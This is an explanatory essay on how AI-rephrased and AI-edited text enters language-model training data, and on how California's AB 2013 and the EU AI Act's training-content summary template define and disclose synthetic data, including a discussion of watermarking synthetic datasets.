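A company that trains a language model often has no list of which parts of its training text are synthetic, because other people and other models helped write it, whereas a hospital that releases a partly synthetic table knows which columns it generated. California and the EU still require AI companies to publish summaries of their training data, including whether any of it is synthetic. Their rules define "synthetic" differently, and neither definition covers everything a model wrote or rewrote.

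### How AI wording gets into training data

If the newspaper puts the restructured swimming-pool article on its website and an AI company downloads the page for training, the company has collected AI-edited text, probably without knowing it. The company may then have its own model rephrase the article, for example as questions and answers about the closure. It may also pay an annotator, someone who writes or grades training examples, to explain why councils close swimming pools. If the annotator asks a chatbot for a draft and tidies it up, the supposedly human answer is partly AI-generated too.

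The company has good records only for the web pages it rephrased with AI, since it chose the model, wrote the prompt and can keep the original page. For other web text it has to rely on detectors, which do badly on writing that is part human and part AI. It can forbid annotators to use chatbots, but those paid per answer have a reason to ignore the rule.

Developers also often rephrase training text deliberately. Wang and Renda (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, call rewrites a standard part of the text used for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

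### How rephrasing works

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) separates rephrased web pages from "textbook-style" text that a model writes from scratch. For the rephrased kind, the researchers sampled pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. They then prompted a language model either to rewrite the pages in clear, well-structured English in the style of Wikipedia or to present the same information as a conversation of questions and answers.

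*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tested different prompts, rewriting models, source pages and other data to mix with the rewritten text. The best combination produced FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens.

Wang and Renda tested whether rephrasing helps a company that has run out of human text and has no better model to learn from:

1. They fixed a set of "natural" documents and trained a model on it.
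2. That model rewrote the documents.
3. A new model of the same size trained on data that included the rewrites.

The new model did better than the best model trained only on the natural documents, at every tested size up to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In another experiment, a model trained on rewrites predicted text from several kinds of website better than the model that wrote the rewrites, and its training took a tenth of the computation.

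### California's definition

California's AB 2013, a 2024 law, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. It covers systems released since January 2022 that the public in California can use. The text archived in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) defines synthetic data generation as a process that uses seed data to create artificial data with "some of the statistical characteristics of the seed data".

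This definition fits a synthetic hospital table well. It also fits a rephrased article, with the original as the seed, although "statistical characteristics" does not usually mean facts such as the date of a council vote. It fits less well when a developer asks a model to explain photosynthesis to a ten-year-old and trains on the answer, because there is no obvious seed unless the prompt or the answering model's own training data counts. Read strictly, the definition could therefore include partly synthetic text and exclude fully AI-generated text.

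The developer must disclose whether it used synthetic data generation, but need not say how much or with which model. It may also explain what the synthetic data was for. Separately, it must disclose any "cleaning, processing, or other modification" of the datasets and the purpose of those changes. A company that regarded rephrasing as cleaning would therefore still have to mention it.

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued to stop the law on 29 December 2025, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. It argues that California is compelling it to speak, that the law is too vague, and that revealing trade secrets would amount to an unconstitutional taking of its property. In early March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his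 criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that an appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. The duty to disclose still applies. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so a ruling for California would not settle whether the law is constitutional. One judge asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. This is a fair question, because the law lists twelve topics without specifying how much detail it requires.

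### The EU's definition

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as the large models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. Section 2.5 covers synthetic data that the provider created, or had created for it, to train a model directly on another model's output. The main examples are distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, and alignment using AI feedback.

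No seed is necessary, so the explanation of photosynthesis clearly counts. The provider must also name any general-purpose models on the market that generated the data, and give some information about any other models that did. This is more useful than California's yes-or-no answer, because someone who knows of a fault in the generating model can check for it in the new one.

Section 2.5 excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich data", and the Commission's examples of enrichment include text descriptions of images. A company could therefore use a model to caption a billion photographs, train an image generator on the photographs and captions, and still answer "no" to the question about synthetic data.

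It is less clear whether rephrasing counts as cleaning. A prompt that asks for clear, coherent English sounds like a request to clean up a messy page. Under the template, providers also should not list a dataset again merely because they filtered or pre-processed it. But the examples of enrichment add something alongside the original, whereas rephrasing replaces the original with a model's sentences, and the new model trains directly on those. Rephrased text therefore fits better in Section 2.5. A provider could still argue that rephrasing is cleaning, and the Commission could have settled the question by adding an example.

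### Where each kind of text is reported

The table applies both sets of rules. The EU column gives the section of the template in which the text would appear.

| Text | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages that the developer's model rephrased | Synthetic data, and probably also modification | Synthetic data (2.5), unless rephrasing counts as cleaning |
| A free public dataset of pages that someone else rephrased | Unclear, since another organisation did the generating | Public datasets (2.1) |
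| Web pages that their own writers edited with AI | Ordinary web data | Crawled data (2.3), or public datasets (2.1) if they came from Common Crawl |
| Answers that annotators wrote with a chatbot | Probably human-made data | Other sources (2.6), or synthetic data (2.5) if the provider knows |

Neither set of rules treats AI-edited web text as synthetic. California's question covers data generation during a system's development, and the reporter who restructured her article was not developing a system. The EU's section covers only data that the provider created or commissioned. The EU template also mentions synthetic data as something a provider could describe when it uses a smaller public dataset, and "synthetic data libraries" as a type of website it might have crawled, but neither mention would draw attention to a newspaper's edited articles.

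The same words can therefore fall into different categories. If the newspaper's model restructures the article before publication, the result is web data, but if the AI company downloads the reporter's own version and has the same model make the same changes, the result is synthetic data. This distinction is reasonable given what a company can be expected to know, but it makes the answer a poor guide to how much of the training text came from models.

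How the annotator's answer is reported also depends on what the provider knows. An answer from a chatbot is another model's output, produced on the provider's behalf, so Section 2.5 should apply. But a provider that believes a person wrote the answer will report it under Section 2.6, which covers material from human annotators. The provider has little reason to investigate, because human-written data is more prestigious.

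Rephrasing is easiest to miss when the text comes from a public dataset. If the dataset is large, meaning it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type used to train the model, the provider must give its name and a link. Anyone who follows the link to FinePhrase, for example, can learn how its makers produced it. For a smaller dataset, the provider only has to give a general description, which doesn't have to mention that the text is synthetic.

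### Why the category matters

The EU wants the summaries to help people enforce their rights. For a publisher, the most useful part is the list of websites the provider crawled. Large providers must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken, and smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

The template does not state that a provider must list the source of rewritten text. Suppose an AI company rephrases 50,000 articles from a large newspaper, deletes the originals, trains only on the rewrites and names the rephrasing model in Section 2.5. The company would have a weak case for leaving the newspaper's domain off the list. It could argue that the duty covers only content that it crawled and used for training, and that it used only its own model's sentences. But the facts and much of the structure still came from the newspaper, and the Commission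 asks about in-house generating models partly to stop providers from circumventing the other sections.

Other readers need the synthetic entry itself. A business choosing between two models may want to know whether both learned from the same third model and so might share its mistakes. A researcher studying how a model handles Polish or Welsh needs to know whether the training text came from native speakers.

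The disclosures companies have published so far would not help readers much. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers synthetic data in one sentence: "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." The business news site PYMNTS found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named specific datasets in its California disclosure.

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for EU summaries of training content and found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Their paper, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), grades four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft. Three of the five scored 100% for transparency in the section on synthetic and other data. Hugging Face's scored 60%, because it lacked a field for naming the models that generated the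 data and put the information in the wrong place. Microsoft's scored 9%. The researchers worked from the published documents, so a high score shows that a provider completed the form well, but not that it reported its amount of synthetic data correctly.

The larger companies have started to catch up. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before the AI Office could begin to enforce the rule. For a large company, the maximum fine is the same as under the marking rules. The AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the training data. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

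### Training on a mixture

Wang and Renda's results show that web pages rephrased by a model can improve a model trained on them, even when the rewriter is no larger and has seen nothing new. A plausible reason is that a model learns more from the same facts in new wording than from repeats of the same page. Fear of model collapse once made any synthetic text in a training set look like contamination. In the 2024 experiments that made the term widely known, each model learned mostly or entirely from the previous model's output, and rare material disappeared over the generations. Companies that rephrase web pages instead start every rewrite from a page outside the model.

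They treat the synthetic share as a quantity to optimise. Their formula predicts a model's error from its size, the amount of training text, the fraction of that text that is rewritten, and the number of times the model trains on the natural documents. It also counts the computation used for rewriting.

The results have limits. Leading models are far larger than 3 billion parameters, and Wang and Renda measured how well a model predicts text, not whether its answers are true. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), which tests rewriting in Portuguese, points out that most such studies use English. Still, the evidence no longer supports treating a high synthetic share as a defect in itself. How much human material the synthetic text was made from matters more, and neither disclosure rule requires a company to reveal that.

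### What a wrong count would hide

A hypothetical training set contains 100 billion tokens: 30 billion rephrased by the company's model, 69 billion of web text and 1 billion of annotators' answers. In this example, AI also wrote or heavily edited 30% of the annotators' answers and 10% of the web text. The web figure is close to the 9% of newspaper articles that a detector flagged in the American count.

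| What the company counts as synthetic | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it regards rephrasing as cleaning | 0 | 0% |
| Its own rewrites | 30 billion | 30% |
| Its own rewrites and the annotators' AI answers | 30.3 billion | 30.3% |
| All of these and the AI-edited web text | 37.2 billion | 37.2% |

The public would not see these percentages, because the European Commission does not require companies to disclose the exact mix of sources. A company with 0.1% synthetic text and one with 90% could both tick "yes". Companies must report the total size of their training text, but only as one of three very broad ranges. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

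A wrong figure for the share of AI text in training data can mislead the company's own engineers. An engineer might compare "natural" web text with a mixture containing 30% AI rewrites to measure the effect of adding AI text. If a tenth of the natural text was already AI-edited, the comparison shows only the effect of adding more, and the engineer may choose the wrong proportion for the next model.

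Counting rewrites as human text also overstates how much independent information the dataset holds. If the 30 billion rephrased tokens come from pages already in the web text, they repeat those pages' claims in new words, and may introduce errors. A rewriter that altered one claim in every 200 documents, for instance by changing "roughly" to "exactly", would put 500,000 altered documents into a set of 100 million. An engineer who did not know that one model had rewritten them all might take the agreement between them as confirmation.

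The share of synthetic text in a dataset depends on whether it is measured in documents or tokens. In *Recycling the Web* (2025), high-quality original pages averaged 1,451 tokens and their rewritten versions 719. With one rewrite for every original, synthetic text makes up half of the documents but only a third of the tokens. The short question-and-answer texts in the same paper averaged 67 tokens. If these replaced the rewrites, synthetic text would still be half of the documents but about 4% of the tokens. It is also unclear whether a 600-word article in which AI corrected 20 words should count as 20 synthetic words or 600.

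### Whether a synthetic dataset needs a mark

Marking AI-generated text would make it easier to count the synthetic text in training data, and the AI Act already requires providers to mark what their systems generate. The European Commission's guidelines on that duty do not mention training datasets, so whether it covers them has to be inferred from more general passages.

Under point 60, text means characters, or numbers in a particular sequence, that people can read and understand. Rephrased articles are plainly text, and a generated hospital table might be. Points 65 and 66 exclude output that only reproduces or arranges existing content, and data that a system only observes or records. These exclusions do not cover rephrasing. Point 65 also excludes internal analysis that extracts and structures data but does not summarise it. That would exclude the output of a program that extracts the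 dates of council votes from 10,000 articles, but not the output of one that summarises each article.

Points 67 and 68 are more helpful to developers. The duty does not target material that nobody is meant to interpret, verify or act on, and the exclusion for output that passes between machines without human exposure is also here. Three situations look different under these points:

- A company's model rephrases pages and a training program consumes them automatically. No mark seems necessary.
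- Engineers read 200 of the rewrites to check their quality. This is human exposure if one takes the words literally, but the engineers know exactly what they are reading. The AI Act's exclusion for research and development before a model's release may also apply.
- The company publishes the rewrites as a free dataset. It means them for machines, but anyone can open the files, and somebody could post a rephrased news story as though a reporter had written it. The case for a mark is strongest here, and the guidelines leave it open.

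The duty falls on the provider of the generating system, which may not be the organisation that compiles the dataset. A university that uses a commercial chatbot to rephrase pages for a training set will probably receive watermarked text, because the chatbot's provider cannot tell how the text will be used. Watermarks will therefore enter training data even if the law never requires datasets to be marked.

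### Marks as false patterns

Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency as Architecture*, argue that marking and training are in conflict. As it applies to synthetic data, their argument runs:

1. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires marks that both people and machines can read, and it applies to synthetic datasets.
2. A mark that persists in the data may become a pattern that a model learns in place of the real content.
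3. Marks meant for machines often disappear when engineers compress, resize, crop or convert files.
4. Providers therefore cannot satisfy the law by adding marks to an existing process.

One proposal is to offer two versions of each dataset, one with a mark that people can recognise and one with a watermark that engineers can remove before training.

The first premise is weaker now than when the paper appeared in March 2026, because the July guidelines limit the marking duty to machine-readable marks and make visible ones optional. The Commission does not require the most damaging kind of mark, a visible stamp across every training picture. The points above also make it doubtful that the duty covers internal training datasets, and Schmitt and colleagues themselves call its scope ambiguous.

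Schmitt and colleagues' second premise is plausible, but they report no experiments of their own, and the danger depends on how the watermarks are distributed. The company training a system to recognise a skin disease might add 270 generated pictures to its 1,000 photographs. If all 270 show the disease, every watermarked picture in training shows it, and a system that relied on the watermark could miss the disease in real patients, whose photographs have none. If half of the generated pictures show the disease, as half of the real ones do, the watermark doesn't help predict the diagnosis, so the system gains nothing by learning it. Schmitt and colleagues stress the proportion of synthetic data in the set, but the link between the watermark and the right answer is the greater danger, and engineers can check for it.

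A language model is a harder case because it learns to imitate its training text as a whole. A model trained on billions of watermarked words might pick up some of the watermark's bias toward certain words, and its output could then set off another company's detector. Balancing the dataset would not prevent this. The paper does not establish how large the effect is, which would take experiments to determine.

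The third premise is stronger for pictures than for text. Compression changes pixels, but removing duplicate articles or filtering out spam does not change the words of the remaining articles, so a text watermark should survive. Rephrasing the text again with a model that adds no watermark would destroy most of it. Metadata disappears earlier, when a program extracts the plain text from a web page. The second and third premises cannot both hold for the same mark, since a watermark that cropping has erased before training can no longer mislead the model.

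For datasets, a simpler option than two versions is for the compiler to add a column recording which model wrote or rephrased each document, and from which page. Engineers can use the column to select and count documents but leave it out of the training text, so the model can't learn anything false from it. The column would also contain the information needed for both disclosure forms, including the source domains. It would not help someone who finds a rephrased article online after another person has copied it from the dataset.
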